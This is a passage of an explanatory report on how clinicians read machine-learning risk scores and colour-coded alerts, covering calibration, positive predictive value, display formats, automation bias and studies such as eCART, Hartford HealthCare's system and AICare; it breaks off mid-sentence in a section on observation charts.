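# How clinicians read and respond to machine-learning risk displays and colour-coded alerts

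## How does a model's score become an alert?

Hospitals regularly collect data about each inpatient, including pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, drugs and nurses' notes. A clinical prediction model uses such data to estimate how likely an event is, such as the patient needing intensive care by the next day or dying within a year. Some models are simple enough for a nurse to calculate by hand. Others are machine-learning models, which their developers fit to the records of past patients, often hundreds of thousands of them. Clinicians usually see only the model's output, which the hospital's software may display as a percentage in a column, a coloured dot beside the patient's name or a pop-up.

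The model turns patient data into a score. Software compares the score with preset cut-offs and puts the patient in a category, often a colour, which appears on a screen or phone. A clinician reads the result, weighs it against everything else she knows about the patient, and decides whether to act. Any of these steps can fail, and the failures look alike to an observer. For example, a nurse who ignores a red dot may have misread it, or may have learnt that most red dots are false alarms.

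### Scores and probabilities

A *risk score* is the number a model gives a patient, and it may or may not be a probability. NEWS2, the early warning score that hospitals across NHS England use, is not a probability. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* explains that experts devised it from clinical experience, and that staff calculate it from vital signs alone, without age, frailty or blood tests. A *predicted probability* is the model's estimate of the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a stated event will occur within a stated time, such as a 20% chance of death or intensive care within 24 hours. A score of 20 can't be read as a probability until somebody has counted what happens to patients who score 20.

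A risk score is easy to mistake for a probability because so many scores run from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of eCART, a machine-learning score for patients on general wards. The model computes a probability of death or transfer to intensive care, which is then rescaled to a score between 0 and 100 "for ease of interpretation". The average live score was 53 in a sample of 162,335 hospital stays, but only about 3.5% of the roughly 206,000 stays from which that sample came included a deterioration. A clinician who read 53 as a 53% risk would therefore overestimate the danger to an ordinary patient many times over.

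Scores from different makers use different scales. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. For each score, they chose the cut-off that raised about as many false alarms as a 7 on the original NEWS. On NEWS, 19.1% of readings of 7 or more preceded a deterioration within a day. The matching cut-off for eCART was 97, and the share was 23.3%. For the Deterioration Index sold by Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, the cut-off was 54 and the share 14.5%. Each percentage covers all readings at or above the cut-off, so 23.3% is not the risk of a patient who scores exactly 97. On the Rothman Index, another of the six, a lower score means a sicker patient.

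### Calibration

If a model's output is a probability, it can be checked against how often the event occurs. Agreement between the two is called *calibration*. When a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish this from discrimination, a model's ability to give higher estimates to patients who will have the event than to patients who won't. Researchers usually report discrimination as the area under the curve, or AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the risks shown on the screen too low.

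This matters for alerts because an alert fires when the predicted risk reaches a fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which another group tested on two million patients. A version of the Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), so a comparison on AUC alone would slightly favour it, but it overestimated risk. With the customary cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

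Calibration also describes a model's accuracy for groups of patients, and only to a limited extent. Van Calster and colleagues consider it unachievable for a model to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics. A model can also be well calibrated in one range of scores and less so in another. Churpek and colleagues found that eCART's predictions agreed closely with events at the lower scores but understated the risk at the higher scores, where alerts fire.

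### A ward of 1,000 patients

A *threshold* is the score at which the display changes or an alert fires. Thresholds divide scores into a few ordered categories, called *risk grades*, such as low, medium and high. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate during their stay. The model predicts each patient's probability of deteriorating, and the hospital has set thresholds at 8% and 30%.

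| Risk grade | Predicted probability | Patients | Deteriorate | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% or more | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Yellow | 8% to under 30% | 86 | 14 | 16% |
| Green | under 8% | 874 | 10 | 1.1% |

For the red and yellow rows, the last column gives each colour's *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of patients flagged with that colour who have the event.

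If the hospital alerts staff to both yellow and red patients, 126 patients trigger an alert. Thirty of them deteriorate and 96 do not, so the alert's PPV is 24%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the event who are flagged, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the event who are not flagged, is 864 out of 960, or 90%. If the hospital alerts staff to red patients only, it catches 16 of the 40, with 24 false alarms. Sensitivity drops to 40% and specificity rises to 97.5%.

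Adding yellow to the alert catches 14 more patients but adds 72 false alarms, about five for each extra patient caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm burdens staff and how much a missed alert harms a patient. A separate literature covers how to choose thresholds. Under either policy, ten patients rated green deteriorate without triggering an alert.

An alert with 90% specificity is wrong three times out of four here because patients who stay well outnumber those who deteriorate by 24 to one, so a tenth of the first group is many more patients than three quarters of the second. PPV therefore depends on how common deterioration is among the patients as well as on the model. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 15 true alerts and 98 false ones, a PPV of 13%.

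PPV can also rise when a score is used in a new population, as it did with Epic's End of Life Care Index, which rates a patient's risk of dying within a year from 0 to 100. Epic grades patients as low, medium or high risk with thresholds at 15 and 45, and warns in its documentation that the score is not meant as a calibrated prediction. It set the upper threshold so that 25% of high-risk patients in a general population would die within the year. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) tested the index on 1,283 outpatients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, and 38% of the high-risk group died within the year. The index discriminated less well than Epic had reported for cancer patients (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.86), but its PPV was higher because 23% of these patients died within a year, against about 1.5%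 in the population on which Epic built the index.

The invented ward's figures are close to those from a real hospital. In the Yale New Haven data, 4.6% of stays included a deterioration, and Edelson and colleagues calculated that eCART with a threshold of 97 would have flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76% of those deteriorations. The invented ward's yellow-and-red alert flags 12.6% and catches 75%. (At least one author of the study is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART.) Readers of such studies need to check whether sensitivity was calculated by stay or by reading, because the same eCART threshold had a sensitivity of only 42.5% by reading. A stay counts as a success if the patient's score crosses the threshold even once before the deterioration, but counting by reading makes every below-threshold score in the last 24 hours a miss.

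### From the display to the bedside

Once a hospital has set its thresholds, it has to decide how a red grade will reach staff. A *passive display* is a score or colour that clinicians can see, such as a column in the patient list, but that doesn't interrupt them or summon anyone. An *interruptive alert* is a message that clinicians must view or dismiss before they can continue working. Hospitals can also send the message to someone who is not looking at the record. At four of the seven Yale New Haven campuses, rapid response nurses, whose job is to go to deteriorating patients, received alerts on mobile devices.

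Papers use "active" and "passive" inconsistently. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol*, the plan for a trial of prediction rules in primary care, calls pop-ups "active" and anything that does not interrupt "passive". In *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a coloured notice at the side of the anaesthetist's screen. The team calls it "active" because staff can readily see it, but it is passive by the definition above because it interrupts nobody.

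Before an alert goes live, a hospital can run it in silent mode, in which the software computes alerts but doesn't display them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 clinicians and administrators at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where silent testing usually lasts a few weeks and sometimes a month. The hospital can use this period to measure how often the alert would fire and how often it would be right, but not how clinicians would respond to it.

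The wording of an alert is a separate choice from whether it interrupts the clinician. A *descriptive flag* states a finding or risk without saying what to do ("high risk of deterioration"). A *prescriptive recommendation* names the action to take ("call the rapid response team"). *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, on prediction models in cancer care, calls the two styles assistive and directive, and suggests that clinicians may adopt directive models more readily.

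The clinician then decides whether to follow the alert or recommendation. Deciding not to is called an *override*. Some systems let the clinician close the message, while others, which the primary-care protocol calls mandatory, require the clinician to either take the action or give a reason. An override can be the right decision. With a PPV of 24%, if clinicians on a ward followed every alert, they would escalate care for 96 patients who were not going to deteriorate. Researchers therefore have to look at the patient to judge whether an override was right.

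The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the experimenters made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, these results measure how readers respond to supposed machine advice and do not predict how often a working system would mislead them.

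### The whole chain at one hospital network

Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, has built every one of these steps. Its team first described the system in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), then in a refereed version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*. Each morning an automated pipeline extracts every inpatient's data and updates the predicted probabilities of discharge and of transfer to intensive care within 24 and 48 hours, of death during the stay, and of each discharge destination. The AUCs range from 75.7% to 92.5%, and the team reports that the models are well calibrated.

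The designers of the Hartford system added colour-coded alerts, with the stated purpose of communicating the predictions to the clinical teams. A green alert marks a patient who is likely to be ready for discharge, and a red alert marks one who is likely to deteriorate. With only a list of probabilities, a doctor would have to interpret the number for each outcome and each patient, since a 30% chance is unremarkable if it refers to going home tomorrow but an emergency if it refers to intensive care.

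At Hartford, green and red alerts come from predictions of different events, whereas green, yellow and red in the invented ward are ranges of a single probability. The absence of a green alert at Hartford therefore does not mean that a patient is in danger. Three months in, the designers lowered the threshold for green because staff asked them to, so a green alert then indicated a somewhat less certain discharge than before.

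Physicians, nurses and case managers still decide when a patient leaves, according to Daniel Kombert, a physician executive at Hartford. He called the tool a "discharge consultation" in remarks reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Algorithm helps Hartford HealthCare drop hospital stays*. More than 200 of these staff use it in their daily review. According to the peer-reviewed paper, doctors now start the administrative work of discharge earlier, and the average stay has shortened by 0.63 days. The team forecasts a gain of $52 million to $67 million a year. The network also has a commercial interest in such software. Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) describes a hospital-operations software company that Hartford created with Dimitris Bertsimas, an applied mathematician at MIT.

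### Preference, comprehension, decision, patient outcome

An AUC or a calibration curve describes a model before anyone sees its output. Once clinicians are involved, a study can measure four more things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

*Preference* is which format clinicians say they like. It is easy to collect but can be misleading. In the usability study *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, some clinicians preferred the noninterruptive version of an alert because it fitted their work better, but seven of the 12 participants did not notice that version quickly and needed someone to show them where it was.

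*Comprehension* is whether clinicians interpret the display correctly, for instance whether they can state the patient's probability of disease after seeing it. *Visualization formats of patient-reported outcome measures in clinical practice*, a systematic review of ways to chart patients' own reports of their health, separates accuracy of interpretation from preference.

*Decision* is what clinicians do, or say they would do. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) measured it alongside comprehension in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*. They randomly assigned British doctors to one of four presentations of the same test result for a fictitious disease, including a text summary and a tree of patient counts. They then asked each doctor for the probability of disease and, separately, whether they would investigate further or treat. Doctors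 can choose sensibly or badly whether or not they get the probability right.

*Patient outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as death, complications or an avoidable stay in intensive care. Churpek and colleagues caution that good discrimination may not improve patient outcomes. The score has to prompt bedside staff to do something that saves lives, and the event has to be preventable. Hospitals do not always judge alerts by patient outcome. The administrators whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed, and one member of the information systems staff thought an alert that clinicians accepted 20% of the time was very good. The clinicians wanted to know whether an alert changed treatment and helped patients. Hartford's shorter stays are hard to place on this list because a shorter stay benefits the hospital whether or not the patient is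 better off. Data on readmissions and deaths are needed to tell whether patients benefited too.

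## How do clinicians read a predicted probability?

In the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 14 of the 86 patients coded yellow (16%) deteriorated. Suppose the model gives one of them, a woman, a 16% probability of deteriorating. The hospital's software could accurately display her risk in at least six ways.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the format keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
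| Percentage | 16% risk of deterioration during this stay | The size of the risk | Whether 16% is high for this ward |
| Count | 16 of 100 patients like her deteriorate | The size of the risk, with the 84 who stay well easy to picture | The focus on one patient |
| Multiple | 4 times the ward average | How she compares with a typical patient | The size of the risk, unless the reader knows that the average is 4% |
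| Rank | 80th highest risk of 1,000 | Whom to see first | The size of the risk, and the gap between neighbouring patients |
| Word | Moderate risk | A quick impression | The number, which each reader has to guess |
| Range | 10% to 25% | The uncertainty of the estimate | A single value to compare with a threshold |

The percentage and the count give the same information, but the multiple and the rank give less. If only 1% of the ward's patients deteriorated, a patient at four times the average would have a risk of 4% and would be green. The rank doesn't show absolute risk either, because some patient ranks first every day, even when nobody on the ward is in danger. The word is the vaguest of the six, because a patient with a 16% risk could be described as "unlikely to deteriorate" or, by this ward's standards, "at high risk".

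The range in the table is a confidence interval, which gives the values that fit the data reasonably well. With 14 events among 86 yellow patients, the 95% confidence interval for the share who deteriorate runs from about 10% to 25%. The yellow grade's limits, 8% and 30%, only define which predictions the hospital colours yellow. A clinician who sees a range on a screen needs to know whether it is a confidence interval or the limits of a colour grade.

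### Relative and absolute risk

Relative figures make a stronger impression than absolute ones. Researchers in Geneva sent randomised questionnaires about a hypothetical treatment to every doctor in the city and to 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011), respondents rated the treatment highest when they read the relative reduction in deaths, and lowest when they read the absolute survival rates. The wording swayed doctors about as much as patients. Respondents judged most accurately when they saw absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together.

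One possible reason is that doctors do not know the baseline risk to which the relative figure applies. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* makes this argument about treatments. A drug that halves the risk of death saves 50 lives in every 1,000 patients if the baseline risk is 10%, but only 5 if it is 1%. Earlier experimenters assumed that physicians knew the baseline, so they may have mistaken missing information for poor reasoning. On a ward, the remedy would be to show the average as well, as in "16%, ward average 4%".

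In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, the most direct test of absolute against relative predictions, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) recruited 70 American oncologists who treat lung cancer. Of these, 51 answered every question, and more than half of the 51 were professional contacts of the lead investigator. Each oncologist read short descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, one each with a good, intermediate and poor prognosis. For each patient, they estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress, and whether they would begin advance care planning, a discussion of the treatment the patient would want later.

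The oncologist then saw the same case again with one added sentence from a hypothetical algorithm. There were three versions of the sentence:

- The absolute version gave a range of months, such as a life expectancy of 18 to 24 months.
- The reference-dependent version compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients and called the prognosis good, intermediate or poor.
- The combined version gave both.

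Every oncologist saw each version once, with a different patient each time, and the researchers randomised which version went with which patient.

The researchers compared each answer with a benchmark life expectancy for that patient. They took the benchmarks from the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, a published score, and adjusted some after feedback from a focus group of five oncologists. The benchmarks were 4.5, 21 and 35 months, and an estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of the benchmark.

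| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Case only | 54.9% | |
| Reference-dependent prediction | 56.8% | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Absolute prediction | 82.3% | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

These gains are harder to interpret than they look, because the researchers centred the displayed range on the benchmark they used for scoring. For the patient with a benchmark of 21 months, they accepted any answer from 14 to about 28 months, and the algorithm's sentence gave 18 to 24. An oncologist who copied any number from that sentence would have scored as accurate without reconsidering the case. The same was true of the patient with a benchmark of 35 months, whose displayed range was 30 to 40. The reference-dependent sentence gave no number of months to copy. The gain of 27.4 points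 therefore partly measures whether oncologists repeated a number they had just read.

The result is still useful because it means that many oncologists accepted the number rather than ignoring it. They may not have been fully aware of doing so, since after seeing a prediction they named the algorithm as the main factor in their estimate in only 19.6% of cases. But the displayed numbers were correct by design, so the experiment didn't test whether the same oncologists would have accepted a wrong one.

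The comparison also confounds two features of the display, because the reference-dependent sentence was relative and also contained no numbers. Parikh and colleagues did not test a relative sentence with a number, such as "shorter life expectancy than 90% of your patients", which might have done better than "poor prognosis".

More accurate estimates had almost no effect on what the oncologists said they would do. Before seeing any prediction, they recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed about two of the 153 recommendations on advance care planning (1.3%) and one of the 153 on palliative care (0.7%). Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, so both rates could have risen.

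The prediction had little room to increase recommendations. For the patient with the poor prognosis, 98.0% of oncologists already recommended planning and 94.1% palliative care. Most of the recommendations that oncologists didn't make were for the patient with the good prognosis, and learning that a patient will probably live for about three years gives an oncologist no new reason to refer her now. Parikh and colleagues suggest other explanations too. The oncologists may have stuck to the answer they had just given, or the new estimate may not have crossed their threshold for referral. The oncologists in the study also recommended both steps more often than oncologists do in practice, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching.

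### Which format do clinicians prefer?

Nurses tend to prefer risk shown as a percentage. *Inpatient nurses' preferences and decisions with risk information visualization* (2023) describes a simulation in which hospital nurses used a system that warned of acute deterioration and showed risk in one of four formats. The nurses worked through three patient scenarios, thinking aloud and saying after each time point what they would do. Six nurses preferred the probability as a percentage, two the relative risk, two the absolute difference in risk, and none the number of persons out of 100.

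There were only ten preferences in total, so the probability format would have lost its majority if one had changed. The comments are probably more informative than the counts. The nurses liked a line marking the average and a graph of the recent trend beside the risk estimate, but disliked confidence intervals and long text.

The nurses also agreed with each other more often on what action to take when they saw the probability format. Agreement helps on a ward where several nurses look after the same patient in turn, but it is a weaker result than correctness because nurses can agree on the wrong action.

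By contrast, most Brazilian doctors in one study preferred a more detailed display. In *Physician preference for receiving machine learning predictive results*, Wichmann, Fagundes and colleagues (2022) asked 69 doctors to try RandomIA, a mobile app that predicts outcomes for patients with COVID-19, and compare three ways of showing its predictions. The most complex combined a bar chart of low, medium and high probability with a probability density graph, a curve that shows how probability is spread over a range of values. For predictions of ventilation, intensive care and death, 62.9% of doctors preferred this version, and 65.4% preferred it for the diagnosis of COVID-19.

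Most of the doctors wanted a detailed statistical graph, while the nurses did not want confidence intervals. The two groups had different tasks as well as different professions. The nurses had to choose an action repeatedly as a patient's condition changed, while the doctors were evaluating an app. Clinicians may welcome more detail when they have time to study it. Both results are about preference, so we can't tell from them whether the people who liked a format understood it better.

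### When counts help

The nurses' lack of interest in counts is surprising, because good experimental evidence shows that counts can help doctors reason. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, describe in full an experiment they had also reported in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). An interviewer visited 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had practised for 14 years on average, and gave each four problems. In each problem, the physician had to work out a test's positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease.

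One problem concerned a stool test for colorectal cancer. In the probability version, 0.3% of people have the cancer, the test is positive in 50% of those who have it, and it is positive in 3% of those who don't. To get the answer, the physician has to multiply 0.3% by 50%, multiply 99.7% by 3%, and divide the first product by the sum of the two:

(0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) = 0.048, or about 5%

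The other version described the same test with counts. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colorectal cancer, and 15 of them test positive. Of the 9,970 without cancer, 300 also test positive. A physician can now see that 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer, which is again about 5%.

Physicians reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. They needed about 25% more time with probabilities. Their most common mistakes were to give the test's sensitivity as the answer or to subtract the false positive rate from the sensitivity, both of which leave out how rare the disease is. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer recalls that the doctors' estimates for the colorectal test ranged from 1% to 99%.

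Hoffrage and Gigerenzer call counts of this kind *natural frequencies*. All the numbers come from following one group of people, so they already reflect how rare the disease is. If each figure had its own denominator (30 in 10,000 have the disease, 5,000 in 10,000 of those test positive, 300 in 10,000 of the rest test positive), the physician would have to do the long calculation again. Two publications from 2011 reached opposite conclusions about natural frequencies, one that people understand them better than probabilities and the other that they are not the best format for a treatment's benefits and harms. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) attributes the disagreement to confusion over the definition, not to conflicting data.

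The distinction matters for risk displays because the model has already combined the base rate with the patient's data. The clinician doesn't need to combine them, whether the screen shows "16%" or "16 of 100". The German experiment is therefore weak evidence for replacing a percentage on a screen with a single count.

This evidence better supports using counts in two other places. One is staff training, where a hospital must explain what an alert means. "The alert flags 126 patients, and 30 of them will deteriorate" is much easier to use than a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 4%.

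The other is when a clinician learns something that the model does not know. Suppose that a new blood test is positive in 80% of patients who go on to deteriorate and in 20% of those who don't, and that the woman with a 16% risk tests positive. Of 100 patients like her, 16 deteriorate, and about 13 of those test positive. Of the 84 who stay well, about 17 test positive. That makes 30 positive tests, 13 of them in patients who deteriorate, so her risk is now about 43%. (The calculation assumes that the test adds information independent of what the model has already used. Otherwise the clinician would count the same evidence twice.)

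### When counts alarm

Counts can also make the same risk seem larger. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied specialists who judge whether psychiatric patients are dangerous. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The respondents read summaries of real cases, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital, and rated each patient as high, medium or low risk.

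Clinicians judged a patient to be much more dangerous when they were given the risk as a frequency than when they were given a comparable probability. The format also affected decisions. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues summarise an earlier finding that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read "20 out of 100 patients" than when they read "20% likely", although both phrases describe the same risk.

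Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to frightening images. "20 out of 100 patients" brings to mind 20 people who commit violent acts, whereas "20% likely" describes one patient who will probably harm nobody. If this explanation is right, the effect should be strongest for vivid outcomes that a clinician would be blamed for. Unexpected death on a ward might be such an outcome, but these experiments concerned violence, so applying their effect size to early warning scores would be a guess.

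In the same survey, clinicians gave lower estimates for the same patients when the answer sheet offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Neither instruction in making such judgements nor a switch to frequencies removed this effect. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* describes the same pattern in two earlier experiments, the second with forensic clinicians. Those researchers concluded that people did not hold probability in mind as a consistent quantity. A clinician's own estimate is therefore an unreliable standard for judging a model's, unless everybody used the same scale.

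### Words

The available evidence is against designers leaving numbers out, despite the trouble they cause. The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* summarises a *Journal of General Internal Medicine* paper warning that patients often overestimate a risk when a doctor describes it only in words such as "common" or "unlikely". The paper recommends that doctors give the number too.

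That advice concerns patients, but the violence survey suggests that "high" risk doesn't correspond to a fixed number for professionals either. Slovic and colleagues found that, at any given likelihood, clinicians rated a patient as higher risk if they had expressed the likelihood as a frequency rather than a probability. To use invented figures, a psychiatrist who had written "10 out of 100" would be more inclined to say "high risk" than one who had written "10%". A hospital can define its own terms by printing the limits of each risk grade. A later section covers grades and their colours.

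### Numeracy and graph literacy

Some clinicians find any number difficult. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked the physicians in their study how often they took statistical information into account when interpreting a test, and 26 answered "very seldom or never" while five answered "frequently". Six said they could not deal with numbers, but they reasoned correctly as often as their colleagues when given natural frequencies. Formal teaching seemed to matter less than format. In a companion experiment with 96 medical students and interns, those who had heard of Bayes' rule, the formula behind the long calculation above, solved 49% of the problems, compared with 47% for those who had not heard of it.

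If clinicians differ in what they can read, a system could match the format to each clinician. *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption in a System* (Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 203 American hospital nurses. The researchers measured each nurse's graph literacy, the ability to extract information from charts, with a 13-item test. They then randomly assigned the nurses to receive advice as text alone, text with a table, text with a graph, or whichever of the three matched their score. The tables and graphs compared the patient's projected outcome with and without the recommended action. The nurses updated care plans for two hypothetical palliative care patients over three simulated shifts.

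Tailoring did not help. Nurses in the tailored group took 21.9 minutes on average, compared with 17.8 with text alone, 20.5 with a table and 22.9 with a graph. None of the differences from the tailored group was significant by the trial's standard. Nurses in every group accepted between 87% and 90% of the recommendations, so no format could have raised acceptance much further.

Nurses with low graph literacy took about 50% longer with a graph than with text alone. "Low" meant 10 or fewer correct answers out of 13, so these nurses could still read charts to some extent. Numeracy, measured separately, had no clear relation to speed. The trial measured time and acceptance, not understanding, and a nurse who spends longer on a graph may also understand more from it. For a busy ward, though, the result is a reason to print the number beside every graph, so that nobody has to read the graph to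 find it.

### Trends and the age of the data

Clinicians repeatedly ask to see whether a patient is getting better or worse, which a single number does not show. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses about prototype early warning displays that used eCART scores, and the participants wanted to see the direction of change. One physician noticed that a patient's score had risen from 1.8 to 3.0, and said he would probably give less attention to a high score that was falling.

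That habit is reasonable for sorting a long list, but it can mislead. In the invented ward, a patient whose risk has fallen from 45% to 32% is still red, and she is in more danger than a patient whose risk has doubled from 5% to 10%. A nurse who saw only the arrows would go to the second patient first, so a display needs to show the level of risk as prominently as its direction.

How far back a trend should go depends on where the clinician works. One physician told Butler and colleagues that he would want about 72 hours of data in intensive care but about 8 in an emergency department. Participants also found odds ratios and percentiles hard to interpret, because both depend on a comparison group and it was not obvious which group that was. They did not like "comet graphs", which used colour and tail length to show how a measurement had varied and how old it was.

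The participants liked a simpler way to show the age of the data, which was to grey out laboratory results more than about 18 to 24 hours old. Software can recalculate a score every few minutes from a blood test taken yesterday, and the new score then looks more current than the data behind it. One physician said that after giving fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, he would recheck the pressure at 15 and 30 minutes, and he doubted that the score would take the treatment into account.

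Missing data can also distort a trend line. AICare, a system used in several Chinese hospitals, plots a patient's predicted risk at each visit. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain that the model may reuse the last recorded value when a measurement is missing. A flat stretch of the line can therefore mean either that the patient was stable or that nobody repeated the test. One obstetrician who tried the system was sceptical for this reason.

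Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 clinicians, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. Each clinician assessed ten real, anonymised patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. They assessed the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and of premature birth for pregnant women. Besides the risk curve, AICare shows the factors that influenced the prediction, a comparison with other patients, and written advice from a language model.

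The clinicians rated the risk curve the most useful component, at 83 out of 100, but the lowest-rated component scored 77. Several complained that laboratory values drawn over the curve cluttered it, and one senior nurse wanted the main curve to be larger. Obstetricians needed the time axis in weeks of pregnancy, while kidney specialists needed calendar dates.

With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental workload (42 against 47 on a 100-point scale) and more confidence in their assessments (3.7 against 3.3 out of 5). Both differences were statistically significant. The evidence that they became more accurate is much weaker. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right in 29 of 40 assessments with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%), and chance could easily produce that gap. The study is too small to rule out that AICare made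 clinicians more confident without making them more accurate, which would be a bad outcome. It also can't isolate the effect of the trend line, because the static summary lacked the predictions and every other AICare feature as well.

Senior and junior clinicians read the curve differently. In screen recordings, the nine senior clinicians pointed to individual moments on the curve about twice per case on average, and the three junior clinicians less than once. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the seniors were checking AICare's predictions and the juniors were relying on them. In the accuracy comparison, the five senior clinicians were more accurate with AICare than without it (80% against 56%), and the three junior clinicians were less accurate (60% against 73%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the juniors' decline amounts to two assessments out of 15.

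## What do colours and risk grades add, and what do they hide?

A percentage, a count or a trend line helps a clinician judge one patient, but a nurse in charge of a ward first has to decide which patients to look at. She would have to read every number in a column of percentages, but a red dot among grey ones catches her eye wherever it is in the list. This only works while most of the list is plain. In the invented ward, 126 of the 1,000 patients are yellow or red. If the hospital lowered its thresholds until half the list was coloured, the nurse would have to read row by row again.

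Colour also signals urgency and suggests an action. On the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS) chart, a paper chart for recording vital signs in Australian hospitals, a reading in a purple band means that staff should call the emergency team at once. *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* (Van Belle and Van Calster, 2015) proposes coloured displays for prediction models and suggests that each colour could stand for a different procedure. A bare "16%" contains no such instruction, so adding a colour can turn a description of risk into something close to a recommendation. If the hospital hasn't specified how staff should respond to yellow, each nurse has to guess.

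### What a grade discards

The software colours a patient's dot by replacing her probability with a range. The following example shows the effect on three patients in the invented ward, where yellow starts at 8% and red at 30%.

| Predicted probability | Colour | Share of patients with that colour who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Yellow | 16% |
| 29% | Yellow | 16% |
| 31% | Red | 40% |

A clinician who sees only the colour can do no better than assume the average risk for that colour. That average is nearly double the risk of the patient at 9% and just over half the risk of the patient at 29%. The clinician would also judge the patient at 31% to be about two and a half times as likely to deteriorate as the patient at 29%, although their risks are almost the same.

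Grades can also hide large changes in risk and exaggerate small ones. If a patient's risk climbs from 9% to 29% overnight, her dot stays yellow. If another patient's risk drifts between 29% and 31%, perhaps because of noise in her blood pressure readings, her dot may change colour several times in a shift. Designers can reduce this flicker by turning a dot red at 30% and returning it to yellow only when the risk falls below 25%. But two patients at 27% can then have different colours, depending on their earlier scores.

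Moving the thresholds, which the next section covers, changes which patients a grade misrepresents, but it still misrepresents some. Adding grades narrows the range of risk each one covers but gives staff more colours to learn.

### Experiments with hospital observation charts

Much of the experimental evidence on colour and deteriorating patients comes from paper observation charts, on which nurses record vital signs. Some charts have coloured bands printed behind the graphs, so that an abnormal reading falls on a colour. *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts* (Horswill, Preece and colleagues, 2010) tested 45 doctors and nurses from a Brisbane hospital and 44 novices. Participants memorised the normal ranges and then looked at 48 sets of real patient data, half of which contained one abnormal reading. Each set appeared on one of six charts, and participants had to say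 whether any reading was abnormal and, if so, which.

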